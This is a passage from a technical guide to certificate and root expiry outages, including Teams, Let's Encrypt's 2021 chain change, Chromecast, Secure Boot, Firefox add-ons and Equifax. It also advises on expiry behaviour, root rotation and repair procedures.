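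Another promise was to treat any certificate in use with less than three months left as a service incident. That suits certificates that last a year or more, but a 90-day certificate would trigger an incident almost as soon as it was issued, and staff would soon learn to ignore these incidents. A threshold of half the renewal slack works for any lifetime. It is 15 days before expiry for a 90-day certificate, about 11 days for a 64-day one, about a week for a 45-day one and one day for a 6-day one.

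### Teams on 3 February 2020

Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, stopped letting people sign in on 3 February 2020 because an authentication certificate had expired. Microsoft sent affected customers a post-incident report a week later. Tony Redmond combined it with the company's status notices in Petri's *Teams Certificate Outage Causes Office 365 Tenants Concern*, which gives this timeline in UTC:

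| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13:00 | Users begin reporting that they cannot connect |
| 13:44 | Alerts reach Microsoft's engineers |
| 13:56 | Engineers identify the expired certificate |
| 14:13 | Microsoft posts its first notice |
| 15:03 | Microsoft tells customers the cause |
| 15:40 | Engineers deploy a new certificate |
| 16:20 | Reconnecting clients hit a limit on the connection rate, and Microsoft raises it |
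| 17:14 | Engineers begin restarting selected components |
| 19:50 | Microsoft moves the remaining users' traffic to other servers |
| 20:06 | Microsoft describes the service as largely restored |
| 20:30 | Microsoft closes the incident |

The incident lasted 6 hours and 46 minutes from the first alert to the close. Diagnosis took 12 minutes, or 3 per cent of that time. Obtaining and distributing the new certificate took another 104 minutes, but the timeline does not show how long each step took. The remaining 290 minutes, 71 per cent of the total, came after the deployment at 15:40.

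The rush of returning users accounted for part of that time. Disconnected clients keep retrying, so they all try to reconnect at once when the service recovers. Teams throttled connections, limiting how many clients could connect at once, and this kept out legitimate users until Microsoft raised the limit. By then the company believed most people had their service back. TechRadar's *Microsoft Teams outage was caused by a really embarrassing oversight* also reports that the outage lasted around three hours.

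A minority of users remained affected for the rest of the outage. Engineers restarted components from 17:14, and Redmond thinks they did this to load the new certificate. Microsoft did not give a reason, but his explanation fits the order of events. If he is right, an automatic reload in the deployment script would have avoided much of the afternoon's delay.

Many people noticed nothing, because only users whose authentication token had expired lost access. Users don't need the server that issues tokens until their current token expires, so a fault there can go unnoticed for a while. Redmond noticed the outage when he tried to switch from one organisation's Teams account to another's, which required a new sign-in. His other applications didn't need a new sign-in during the outage, and he kept working as usual.

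Tokens therefore make such an outage build up gradually. If every token lasts an hour and users obtained theirs at evenly spaced times, a quarter of them lose access in the first 15 minutes and all of them within the hour. A monitor that counts total failures will be slow to react to this, as will one that keeps reusing its own valid token. A test account that signs in from scratch every few minutes would fail on its first attempt after the expiry. At Microsoft, the alerts came about 44 minutes after users began reporting problems.

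Microsoft's first response was to review how it deploys and provisions authentication certificates. In its post-incident report, it promised to replace certificates automatically and to schedule manual renewals where automation was not possible. A manual renewal needs the same outside check as an automatic one, and more time before expiry, because it depends on a person being free to do it.

### Microsoft 365 in August 2026

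A much longer Microsoft outage began on 31 August 2026, affecting email, Teams, file storage, security tools and the Copilot assistant. IsDown's *Users may experience issues when utilizing multiple Microsoft 365 services* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's public notices, which give a start time of 15:08 UTC and a preliminary root cause of "an issue within a core authentication configuration" that several services shared. The notices do not attribute the outage to an expired certificate, although early reports did. Microsoft reported full recovery on 3 September.

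The certificate theory came from an error message. On the first evening, Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) published a report from a reader who managed Microsoft 365 accounts for several customers. When he tried to change a setting, he received an internal error stating that a certificate had expired. The message included the certificate's thumbprint, a short code calculated from its contents. The article's headline attributed the outage to a forgotten renewal, but the text said only that Microsoft "appears" not to have renewed a certificate.

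Microsoft's statements suggested a deployment problem. The Stack's *Microsoft 365 outages run into second day* quotes a post on X in which the company said a misconfiguration might be preventing authentication components from "deploying as expected to a portion of infrastructure". Inside IT's *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten* (2026) reports that engineers were testing a manual reset of the configuration on individual servers. They then reapplied the authentication component where it was still needed.

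On 3 September, Microsoft found that an additional fix for its email service had also failed to reach some machines, according to the notices in IsDown's *Investigating user reports of Exchange Online issues* (2026). These machines made up less than one per cent of the infrastructure, but people whose mailboxes depended on them could still lose access to Outlook after the company had counted it as recovered. A check of a few sample servers would very likely have missed the affected machines.

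The error message is good evidence that some part of Microsoft's system rejected an expired certificate that day, but it does not establish why the certificate was still there. Microsoft may have forgotten to renew it, as the headline claimed, or renewed it but failed to get the new one onto every server, which would match the statement about components that did not deploy. The reader would have seen the same message either way. The expired certificate could also have been a side effect of some other configuration mistake.

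Messageware (2026), a security software vendor, called the theory plausible but noted that Microsoft had not confirmed it or yet published a formal review. Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026), last updated in November, reports that Microsoft issued a post-incident report in September and that the public summary does not name an expired certificate as the cause. It is therefore confirmed that shared authentication failed, but expiry is only a suspected cause. Microsoft customers who need to know the cause can ask the company for the September report.

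## Replacing a root or intermediate certificate before it expires

Replacing a root is harder than renewing a server's certificate because the CA, unlike a server operator, controls almost none of the machines that have to change. Every phone, television and server that connects needs the new root in its trust store, usually through a software update, before the CA can stop relying on the old one. An intermediate is easier to replace because servers send it during the handshake, but every server operator still has to install the new one.

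Many clients never get the update that adds a new root. Hoffman-Andrews (2020) explains in *Standing on Our Own Two Feet* that the manufacturer and the mobile carrier commonly modify Android before selling a phone, so both have to rework each new version, and manufacturers often decide that it isn't worth the effort. In September 2020, 33.8 per cent of Android devices ran versions too old to include the root that Let's Encrypt had introduced about four years earlier. Large companies told Let's Encrypt that these devices produced 1 to 5 per cent of their traffic.

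### Cross-signing

A new CA starts with a root that no client has. Let's Encrypt launched in 2015 with the help of IdenTrust, an older CA whose root, DST Root CA X3, was already in all the major trust stores. IdenTrust signed Let's Encrypt's intermediates, a practice called cross-signing, which gave clients a chain to a root they already had. Meanwhile, Let's Encrypt began distributing its own root, ISRG Root X1.

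Cross-signing works because the same name and public key can appear in two certificates with different signers. If the intermediate R3 has signed a server's certificate, a client can check that signature with either of R3's certificates, since both contain the same key. The one the client uses determines which root it reaches.

Three chains matter for what happened in 2021. Each certificate's signer is to its right:

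- **Old chain:** shop.example ← R3 ← DST Root CA X3
- **Long chain:** shop.example ← R3 ← ISRG Root X1 ← DST Root CA X3
- **Short chain:** shop.example ← R3 ← ISRG Root X1

DST Root CA X3 was due to expire on 30 September 2021. Let's Encrypt intended to move everyone from the old chain to the short one well before that, which would have cut off old Android phones. The security researcher Scott Helme wrote about the plan in April 2019 and then about its postponement. In September 2020, Let's Encrypt postponed the change again, to 11 January 2021, because too few Android devices had the new root, but it missed that date too.

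In November 2020, Hoffman-Andrews thought Let's Encrypt was unlikely to get another cross-signature, because a CA that signs for another becomes responsible for everything the other does. Six weeks later, Aas and Gable announced that IdenTrust had agreed to one (*Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates*, 2020). This time IdenTrust would sign ISRG Root X1 itself, and the signature would be valid for three years, although IdenTrust's own root would expire in nine months.

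The arrangement worked because Android deliberately ignores the expiry dates of the roots in its trust store. An old phone could therefore accept the long chain to DST Root CA X3 even after 30 September. Let's Encrypt made the long chain its default on 4 May 2021.

### The intermediate expires, 29 September 2021

Sites began to fail when the version of R3 in the old chain expired on 29 September 2021 at 19:21:40 UTC. Helme had expected no failures. Let's Encrypt had stopped supplying that version by default on 4 May, and its server certificates lasted 90 days, so any issued before the change had expired by 2 August. The operators of the failing sites had renewed their server certificates since May, but their servers were sending the new certificates with the old intermediate.

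Let's Encrypt (2023) later listed mistakes it had seen in ACME clients, including two that would cause this fault. Some clients hard-coded the intermediates, and others downloaded them with the first certificate and never again. Helme mentions another cause, though he cautions that it is outside his expertise. Microsoft's web server, IIS, apparently kept sending the expired R3 until someone restarted it.

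The fault was easy to misdiagnose. Browsers displayed an error that looked as if the site's own certificate had expired, and people on social media told many organisations that it had. An administrator who checked that certificate would have found that it had weeks left. A monitor that reads only the first certificate a server sends would not have detected the problem either. Some clients could still connect normally. Helme's copy of Chrome on Windows 10 found the newer R3 by itself, so an administrator testing with that browser would have seen a working site.

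Most organisations fixed the problem by renewing the certificate and installing everything that came with it. So many did this at once that Let's Encrypt issued certificates more slowly for a while, though its service stayed available.

### The root expires, 30 September 2021

DST Root CA X3 expired at 14:01:15 UTC the next day, less than 19 hours after the intermediate. This time, clients could reject even a correctly configured server with a current certificate and the recommended long chain.

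Some of those clients had never received ISRG Root X1, so they had no valid root to reach. Others had it and failed anyway. The best-known examples used old versions of OpenSSL, a library of encryption code that many servers and devices rely on. With OpenSSL 1.0.2, a connection went like this:

1. The client received the server's certificate, R3, and the version of ISRG Root X1 that IdenTrust had signed.
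2. It looked for R3's signer. Two certificates matched: the ISRG Root X1 that the server had just sent, and the self-signed ISRG Root X1 in the client's trust store.
3. OpenSSL 1.0.2 always preferred the one from the server, so it went on to look for that certificate's signer.
4. It found DST Root CA X3 in the trust store and saw that it had expired.
5. It reported an expired chain, without going back to try the other match from step 2.

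The second match would have given the client a complete and valid chain. The search for a route to a trusted root is called path building. OpenSSL fixed its path building in version 1.1.0, more than four years before Let's Encrypt warned its users about the problem in January 2021. In the same warning, Let's Encrypt listed LibreSSL before version 3.2.0 and GnuTLS before 3.6.14 as having the same fault.

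A server normally sends the same chain to every client, so its operator had to choose between supporting old Android phones and supporting old versions of OpenSSL. The table shows which clients accepted each chain after 30 September, according to Let's Encrypt's compatibility list.

| Client | Long chain | Short chain |
|---|---|---|
| Android 7.1.1 or later | Accepted | Accepted |
| Android 4.0 up to 7.1.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
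| OpenSSL 1.1.0 or later, with ISRG Root X1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| OpenSSL 1.0.x, with ISRG Root X1 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Any OpenSSL without ISRG Root X1 | Rejected | Rejected |

An operator with both kinds of client could have served the long chain on its website and the short chain on its API, using a different hostname for each. Phones mostly visit the website, while other companies' servers mostly use the API.

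### Three workarounds and who could apply them

OpenSSL published three ways round the problem before the expiry date. Two of them require a change on the client:

- **Remove the expired root (client).** Whoever runs the client deletes DST Root CA X3 from its trust store and adds ISRG Root X1 if it is missing. This has no side effects, but someone has to do it on every affected machine.
- **Search the trust store first (client).** OpenSSL 1.0.2 has an option for this, which is off by default. Most applications give their users no way to switch it on, so the developer has to change the program. OpenSSL planned a release that could be built with the option on, but only for customers who paid for premium support.
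- **Send the short chain (server).** The operator configures its ACME client to request the alternative chain. Old Android phones then reject the site.

Catchpoint's *Lessons From An Internet Outage* (2021), a website-monitoring company's incident report, states that clients with OpenSSL 1.0.2 or earlier could not be repaired and that the problem could be fixed only on the server. OpenSSL's first two workarounds contradict this. Fixing the server is still sensible advice for most website operators, because they have no access to their visitors' machines.

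Catchpoint also found that renewing the certificate, which had fixed the previous day's fault, did not fix this one, because the ACME client fetched the long chain again. Its engineer edited the chain file by hand and restarted the web server. Such an edit usually lasts only until the next renewal, when the client writes a new file. Setting the client to request the short chain keeps the fix in place after renewals.

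### Which services failed, and how well it went

Helme collected links to incident reports from affected companies. His list for the intermediate's expiry includes Fortinet, Palo Alto, Blue Coat and Cisco Umbrella, whose products filter or inspect network traffic, as well as Catchpoint and the work-planning service Monday.com. Catchpoint says its alerts began at 19:21:40, exactly when R3 expired.

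The list of organizations affected by the root's expiry is longer and includes Shopify, Xero, Heroku, Netlify, Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean, OVH and Wikimedia. The first widely reported failure was at Google Cloud Monitoring, which showed servers with Let's Encrypt certificates as down. Microsoft's Azure Application Gateway, which passes visitors' requests on to a customer's own servers, then stopped connecting to servers with those certificates. Helme thinks outdated software, mainly OpenSSL, caused most of the failures on the second day.

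He nevertheless concluded that the expiry "went really quite well", largely because of the new cross-signature. That is fair for phones. A year earlier, a third of Android devices were on course to get certificate errors on every Let's Encrypt site, and the long chain kept most of them working. His list names companies but doesn't include numbers of users or hours of downtime, so it can't be used to compare the remaining damage with the damage avoided.

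The verdict is too generous to the cloud providers. An old phone's owner can do little about its trust store, but Google and Microsoft could update their own services and had plenty of warning. In May 2020, sixteen months earlier, the CA Sectigo's AddTrust root had expired, disrupting devices and programs that used the same old versions of OpenSSL. Google engineer Ryan Sleevi published a detailed explanation of the path-building faults at the time. Böck (2021) observes in *Expiration of DST Root CA causes problems with Let's Encrypt certificates* that many of these faults remained when the next root expired.

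Catchpoint blamed the certificate issuer's changes to the chain. Böck blamed software bugs and misconfigured servers, and said none of the problems were Let's Encrypt's fault. Böck has the better case, although Let's Encrypt did decide which clients would break when it chose the long chain as its default. It announced that choice months ahead and offered the short chain to anyone who needed it. But it expected the OpenSSL fault to affect mainly connected devices that no longer received updates, when in fact the failures reached some of the world's largest computing companies.

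The postponements also contributed. Under the original plan, servers would have moved to the short chain as they renewed their certificates, while the old root was still valid. Clients without ISRG Root X1 would have failed over a period of weeks, and sites with problems could have switched back to the old chain. Instead, the long chain hid these weaknesses until the root at its end expired at 14:01 on 30 September. Old OpenSSL had accepted the chain since 4 May, but after the root expired, every affected client failed on its next connection.

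### Chromecast, March 2025

Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, small devices that play video or music sent from a phone, failed on 9 March 2025. In this case, the device presented the certificate and Google's app on the phone checked it. Thomson reported in *The Register* that an intermediate certificate, which Google had created to authenticate the devices, expired at 16:44 UTC after ten years. The app then refused to work with the devices and displayed an "untrusted device" error.

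The hardware was fine, and Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away* notes that unofficial apps such as VLC could still use it. Google could therefore either change its apps to accept the old certificate or put new certificates on the devices. Tom Hebb, a software engineer who had studied the Chromecast closely, estimated that preparing a fix could take more than a month, but Google started sending one out sooner.

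Many owners had made the problem worse by trying a factory reset, the usual fix for a faulty device. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) relayed Google's warning against this. A reset device has to be set up again through Google's app, and the app was rejecting it. Without setup it could not go online, and CyberInsider reported that only connected devices could receive the update. According to Lon.TV's *2nd Generation Chromecast DRM Certs Expired*, devices that had not been reset got new firmware over the internet, while owners of reset devices had to wait for a new version of the app. Some owners got a reset device working earlier by setting their phone's date back to before 9 March.

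Unlike Let's Encrypt, Google could update its clients, both the devices and the app. It could have replaced the certificate at any time in those ten years, but it fixed the problem only after the expiry had cut some devices off from updates.

### Secure Boot, 2026

Secure Boot, a feature of Windows PCs, checks the software that runs before Windows loads. The PC's firmware contains certificates from Microsoft and the manufacturer, and it runs only startup software whose signature matches one of them. Microsoft's certificates dated from 2011, and its *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives their expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

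Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported on 24 October that all the 2011 Secure Boot certificates had expired and that computers without the replacements were still starting, as Microsoft had said they would. They still start because the firmware continues to accept startup software that Microsoft signed while the certificates were valid.

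Microsoft can no longer use the old certificate to sign additions to the list of banned startup software, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) adds that an affected PC will still receive ordinary Windows updates, but not fixes for newly discovered flaws in the startup process. The PC will therefore remain exposed to any new way of bypassing Secure Boot.

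Microsoft had made the new certificates in 2023 but could not send them to every PC right away, because the manufacturer has final control over what the firmware trusts and some models needed new firmware first. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026) describes a rollout over roughly two years, in which Microsoft added models as its data showed that the change was safe on them. The rollout did not include most supported home PCs until June 2026, the month the first certificates expired.

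After the June update to install the replacement certificates, some PCs stopped at an error screen or asked for a BitLocker recovery key, which unlocks an encrypted disk. Many owners cannot find this key quickly. Windows Latest (2026) linked the failures to the certificate change and suggested that HP machines were especially exposed because HP keeps recovery files on the small disk partition that the update needs. If that is right, replacing the certificates stopped some PCs from starting, although the expiry itself did not.

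Some virtual machines running under Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for hosting them, also had problems. Their simulated firmware rejected the new certificate as if it were write-protected. According to Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026), the administrator had to install a fix on both the virtual machine and its host.

Some PCs will never get the new certificates. Microsoft blocks the automatic update on models whose hardware or firmware can't support it (Microsoft, 2026), and a manufacturer that has ended support for a model may never supply the firmware it needs. Microsoft advises owners to leave Secure Boot on, because the old certificates still protect against threats known before the expiry date.

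PCs that miss the next Windows certificate replacement will be harder to fix. Certificates used by Windows Update itself expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). A PC without the replacements will then be unable to connect to Windows Update, which normally delivers them. An administrator can still download and install the right update by hand, but PCs on unsupported versions of Windows will lose the service until someone upgrades them. Most supported versions need the July 2026 security update or a later one before the deadline. PCs that get updates from a company's own update server, known as WSUS, are not affected.

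### Steps for changing a root

These steps are for an organisation that runs its own CA, including a manufacturer whose devices check its certificates. A company that buys certificates from a public CA needs the fourth and sixth.

1. **Publish the new root about ten years before the old one expires.** After about four years, a third of Android devices still lacked ISRG Root X1. Let's Encrypt's figures then show the share without it falling from 33.8 per cent in September 2020 to 6.1 per cent in July 2023, so it halved roughly every 14 months. At that rate, reaching 1 per cent takes about six years from the first figure. Helme puts the typical lifetime of a root at 20 to 25 years, so its replacement should be on its way to clients by about the halfway point. A company that can update all its own devices needs much less time.
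2. **Get a cross-signature for the period in between.** It should come from a root that old clients already have. Its end date matters as much as the root's, so both belong in the inventory.
3. **Measure adoption by connections as well as by devices.** A third of Android devices produced at most 5 per cent of large sites' traffic. One way to measure is to set up a test address whose certificate leads only to the new root, have a sample of clients connect to it, and count the failures. Devices that are switched off or rarely used won't appear in the results, so a manufacturer should compare them with the number it has sold.
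4. **Test old clients with the clock set forward.** Before 30 September 2021, old OpenSSL passed any test run on the current date. With its clock set to October, it would have failed on the first connection. The test should include programs that nobody watches, such as monitoring agents, gateways and payment terminals. Ian Haken, an engineer at Netflix, has written a set of tests for path building that developers can run against their own software.
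5. **Change the default chain while the old one still works.** Let's Encrypt did this when its second cross-signature approached its end. On 8 February 2024 it made the short chain the default but left the long one available on request. It planned to withdraw the long chain completely on 6 June, nearly four months before the cross-signature expired on 30 September. Servers would move over at different times as they renewed, so any failures would be spread over months. Let's Encrypt advised site operators to watch for a sudden drop in visits from Android. Until June, an operator who saw one could request the long chain again.
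6. **Keep an alternative chain and a second way to deliver updates.** The alternative chain should be ready to switch on without new software, and staff should have tried it. The second route matters when clients use the expiring certificate to fetch their updates, as Windows Update does. It could be a file that the customer downloads and installs by hand, provided that the device can verify the file without the expired certificate.

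Some devices will still lack the new root at the end of the transition. Owners of old Android phones could install Firefox, which has its own trust store, but televisions and alarm panels rarely have a similar workaround. The operator should list these devices and the date each will stop connecting, and tell their owners early enough to replace them.

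## Deciding what stops at expiry and how it will be repaired

Some credentials will expire despite the inventory and the renewal job. The program that checks the date determines what happens then. Browser makers have already decided that an expired certificate ends the connection attempt on the public web. An operator can choose what happens in its own software, and often in the equipment it buys, and should do so before the expiry date.

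### Five ways to behave at expiry

| At expiry, the system | What this protects | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Anything a thief could reach with an old credential | Legitimate work stops midway | One wrongful use would do more harm than an outage |
| Refuses new work but finishes the old | Calls, payments and transfers already under way | An intruder who is already connected stays connected | Jobs are short and have a definite end |
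| Runs with fewer functions | The functions people need most | Someone has to rank the functions and test the reduced state | The device is still useful without its online services |
| Runs through a grace period with alarms | Service, while staff repair the fault | A thief gets the extra days too | Somebody will act on the alarm |
| Carries on | Service, with no time limit | The expiry date no longer limits anything | Stopping could injure someone, or another control already limits misuse |

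A system that lets existing work finish after a certificate or token expires needs a time limit, because a connection opened before the expiry may stay open for months. If the longest normal job takes two hours, the system can close anything still running after three.

A system that runs with fewer functions after an expiry should keep its protections and drop conveniences first. Old versions of Firefox failed to do this when one of their root certificates expired on 14 March 2025. They could still open web pages, but Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration* warned that users might no longer receive blocklists of harmful add-ons or lists of revoked certificates.

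A grace period gives a thief as much extra time as an equally longer certificate lifetime would. If a 90-day certificate is due for renewal from day 60 and has a seven-day grace period, the operator has 37 days to repair a failed renewal, and a stolen key works for up to 97 days. Both figures are the same for a 97-day certificate renewed from day 60. The advantage of a grace period is that the software that checks the date can raise an alarm when the period starts, even if the certificate is missing from the inventory, like the one in Ericsson's software. The alarm should reach someone other than the person who missed the renewal, and the grace period needs a fixed end.

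### Firefox add-ons, May 2019

Add-ons are small programs that extend Firefox, for example to block advertisements. Mozilla, which develops the browser, has required a signature on every add-on since 2015 because malicious ones had become a serious problem. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the chain of certificates behind these signatures. A root key, kept offline in a hardware security module (a device that signs with a key without revealing it), signs a new intermediate certificate every few years. The intermediate then signs a separate certificate for each add-on. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one intermediate.

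That intermediate expired early on 4 May 2019, UTC. Firefox checks installed add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so some people lost their add-ons immediately and others much later. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* put the share of users with add-ons at 40 to 50 per cent. Users could still browse, in some cases with less protection. Sophos reported that the expiry disabled NoScript, which blocks web scripts and is an important default protection in Tor Browser, a privacy browser based on Firefox.

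Mozilla had known the expiry date for two years. According to its *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), the team in charge of the signing system thought Firefox ignored expiry dates. This was partly true. In April 2016, add-ons signed a year earlier started to fail, and Mozilla promised in *Recent add-on signature verification errors* to remove the date check, which "was never part of the original plan".

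The engineers explained their reasoning in a bug report, jorgev's *Moving date forward to May 2nd is causing add-on signature "unrecognized issuer" errors*. Mozilla signed every add-on itself, trusted the clocks on its signing machines and could disable a harmful add-on through its blocklist, so an old signature was no reason to reject an add-on. The engineer who reviewed the change approved it but called it "a fragile solution".

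The 2016 change stopped the date check for each add-on's own certificate but not for the intermediate certificate. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, blame the outage mainly on assumptions that the teams never compared. The signing teams believed Firefox did not check dates. The teams that wrote the add-on checks may not have realised that a shared library still checked the intermediate certificate's date, and the testers did not know they needed to test for it. Mozilla had decided that add-ons should keep working after their certificates expired, but its software stopped them. Mozilla had no test that set the clock forward, which would have revealed the problem.

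### The options Mozilla's engineers weighed

Mozilla learned of the failure at about 01:00 UTC and began by limiting the damage. It stopped signing new add-ons and sent out a temporary change that suspended the daily check, so that users whose add-ons still worked would keep them. Mozilla's technical account says this happened immediately, but Mooney's timeline puts it about six hours into the incident.

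The delay meant that more browsers disabled their add-ons before the change reached them. Browsers collected such changes every six hours, so one sent at hour 6 arrived between hours 6 and 12, or at hour 9 on average. If the daily checks were evenly spread, 38 per cent of browsers (9/24) had disabled their add-ons by then. If the change had been sent at hour 1, it would have arrived at hour 4 on average, when the share was 17 per cent. Both figures assume that the browsers stayed online and accepted the change.

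Mozilla considered three repairs:

- **Sign every add-on again.** The signing service could not handle 15,000 add-ons quickly. Users would also have had to update by hand any add-on they had installed from outside Mozilla's site.
- **Change the date that Firefox uses for the check.** Existing add-ons would work again without any change to them, but every user would need a new version of the browser.
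- **Replace the intermediate.** A new certificate with the same name and public key would make the existing signatures valid again, as in cross-signing. Mozilla would have to get it into every browser.

The engineers weren't sure that either the new date or the new intermediate would work, so they worked on both in parallel and ended up using the intermediate. To install it, they wrote a system add-on, which Mozilla can send to browsers remotely. It added the certificate to Firefox's store and made the browser check every add-on again. The engineers signed the system add-on with the new certificate, so it could run while other add-ons could not. Firefox, unlike old OpenSSL, tries another route when the first leads to an expired certificate, so it found the new intermediate.

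Mozilla began sending out the repair at 09:44 UTC, less than nine hours after it learned of the problem. During that time, an engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key. The first few certificates were not quite right, and testing each attempt took an hour or two. The engineers also had to find a way to sign the system add-on while the signing service was switched off.

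Saint-Andre and Miller mention that Mozilla had generated a replacement certificate before the outage, but they don't explain why it could not be used. It probably had a new key, which would have worked for signing future add-ons but not for checking the signatures on existing ones.

### The repair channel and the users it missed

Mozilla sent the repair through Normandy, a system it had built to run experiments (called Studies) in users' browsers. Firefox checked Normandy every six hours and Balrog, the other update system, every twelve, so a browser that stayed online would wait an average of three hours with Normandy and six with Balrog. Releasing a full new version of Firefox would also have been slower. Most users had the repair 6 to 12 hours after Mozilla sent it.

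Normandy did not reach everyone:

- people who had turned off Studies or telemetry, the usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla
- people using Firefox on Android, which had no Studies
- people whose Firefox came from another distributor and did not send telemetry
- people behind a proxy that decrypts web traffic, because Firefox's add-on installer rejects such connections
- people with very old versions of Firefox

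Mozilla released new versions of the browser within 48 hours, which reached most of these people. Some users of versions 47 to 60 had to install an extension by hand, according to Mozilla's running notice. Mozilla released eight versions of the system add-on and six of the browser, the last on 24 May, almost three weeks after the expiry. Some of these corrected earlier fixes, which Mozilla had tested in a hurry, with its outside testers hard to reach that weekend. Some users also lost data stored in their add-ons, and Mozilla found no way to prevent it.

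The choice of channel also created a privacy problem. Some people turned on telemetry only to get the repair, so Mozilla received data they had not wanted to share. In *What we do when things go wrong* (2019), Mozilla promised to delete a week of telemetry and Studies data for all its users.

Afterwards, Mozilla began work on a fast update channel that does not require telemetry. Mooney's list of improvements also includes an audit of everything with an expiry date, a map of all the update channels, weekend cover for testing, and a "big red button" for sending an urgent repair to everybody. Many of these items still needed an owner when Mooney wrote the list, so it is weak evidence of what Mozilla did. Saint-Andre and Miller recommended test machines with their clocks set forward.

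The root expiry of March 2025 is better evidence that planning improved. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Mozilla released Firefox versions with the new root on 9 July 2024, eight months before the expiry. Mozilla also displayed warnings in older versions. Users who kept Firefox up to date didn't have to do anything.

### Equifax, 2017

Equifax, an American credit reporting company, used a device to inspect traffic to its website for signs of an attack. When a certificate on the device expired, encrypted traffic passed through without inspection. The website kept working, so customers had no outage to report.

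*Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the attack on Equifax using the company's documents and interviews with its staff. In March 2017, intruders found a known flaw in the software behind the portal where people dispute errors in their credit reports. Attackers began stealing data on 13 May. They ran about 9,000 database queries and removed the results in small amounts over encrypted connections, which looked like ordinary traffic. The theft lasted about 76 days and exposed the personal data of at least 145.5 million people.

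On 29 July, a network administrator making routine checks replaced the expired certificate. The device started inspecting traffic again, and the administrator noticed signs of an intrusion. Equifax blocked several internet addresses that day and took the portal offline on 30 July.

Two official reports differ on how long the certificate had been expired. Equifax officials told GAO that it expired about ten months before the breach, or around July 2016. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says that Equifax could not see this traffic for 19 months. The committee's staff report, as quoted in the security forum question *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*, dates the expiry to 31 January 2016.

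The theft began about fifteen and a half months after 31 January 2016 and was discovered almost exactly 18 months after that date. The committee's figure of 19 months matches a count of every calendar month from January 2016 through July 2017. A different way of counting can't explain GAO's ten months. The committee's date is more reliable, because it comes from company documents and refers to a named web address. The officials may have had another certificate in mind, since the committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 expire, including 79 used to monitor critical websites. On either account, the device could not inspect encrypted traffic during any of the 76 days of the theft.

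The attackers got in through a flaw in the portal's software that Equifax had not fixed, and they reached dozens of other databases because the company had not separated them and had left passwords unencrypted. The expired certificate didn't cause the break-in, but it probably prolonged the theft considerably, since the administrator saw the intrusion soon after the inspection resumed.

### Does expiry stop the system or the equipment that watches it?

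People notice when a service stops, but they rarely notice when an inspection device, a log collector or a backup program does. Mozilla heard about its expired certificate from users within about an hour, while Equifax took 18 months to replace one on an inspection device. Each inventory entry should therefore record whether the credential's expiry stops the service or only the systems that monitor or protect it.

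Equifax's device let traffic through by default when its certificate expired. By contrast, Cisco (2020) told a customer that its ASA firewall blocks all traffic when one of its components fails, so that an attacker can't get in by causing a failure. If Equifax's device had also blocked traffic, the dispute portal would have gone down on 31 January 2016, and someone would probably have replaced the certificate within a day or so.

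Blocking everything can also be the wrong choice. SoftBank's exchanges restarted because a connection used only for monitoring had failed, and an alarm would have been better for a phone network. But a short outage does less harm than months without inspection when a portal leads to the records of half the US population.

A compromise is to let traffic through for a limited time, perhaps 24 hours, while alerting the on-call engineer, and then block it. The forum poster asked why the Equifax device couldn't keep decrypting and raise a warning. A key still works after its certificate expires, so a manufacturer could design such a device this way, provided visitors' browsers never see the expired certificate.

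The alarm should not depend on the device that has failed. An operator can test the device every day by sending a harmless request that it should flag, and treat a missing alert as a fault. This test also detects failures unrelated to certificates. At Equifax, it would have failed by 1 February 2016, more than fifteen months before the theft began.

### Repairs that need the expired credential

A vendor cannot deliver a repair in the usual way if delivery depends on the expired credential. In January 2026, an expired certificate stopped the Mac versions of Options+ and G HUB, Logitech's apps for setting up its mice and keyboards. The certificate also affected the apps' built-in updater (Logitech, 2026), so users had to find the new installer on the company's website and run it themselves.

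Firefox accepted Mozilla's 2019 repair because only the intermediate certificate had expired. It could still verify the system add-on using the new intermediate and the old root. If the root had expired, no certificate signed by it would have worked. When the root did expire in 2025, features that rely on remote updates stopped working in old versions of Firefox, and users had to install a newer version.

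To find such circular dependencies, the operator can list every step of the repair and the credential it needs. The list should include the engineers' logins, the remote-access network, the signing device, the update server's certificate and the signature on the update itself. People often forget the chat system and the web page with the emergency instructions. Any step that depends on the same intermediate or root certificate as the credential under repair needs an alternative.

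Testers can check the result in the laboratory with its clock set forward. They let the credential expire, wait for the system to stop, and then try to repair it using only the planned channel. The test should include a machine that has just been restarted and one that has been switched off for months, because both may need a credential that a running machine already has in memory.

### The repair procedure

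1. Confirm that the cause is expiry. Connect to an affected machine from outside, read the dates on every certificate in its chain and compare them with the time of the first failure. This took 12 minutes with Teams, but O2 needed about 12 hours to find a fix.
2. Protect what still works. Postpone restarts, because a restart forces new checks, and tell users not to reset or reinstall anything. If machines check their credentials periodically, consider suspending the check.
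3. Issue the emergency credential. If existing signatures depend on the old key, the new certificate needs the same name and key, unless someone may have stolen the key. At least two people should be able to reach the signing device, and they should have a tested template for the certificate.
4. Deliver it through a channel that does not use the expired credential. Try it on a small group first. Start preparing a slower channel at the same time for the machines that the fast one will miss.
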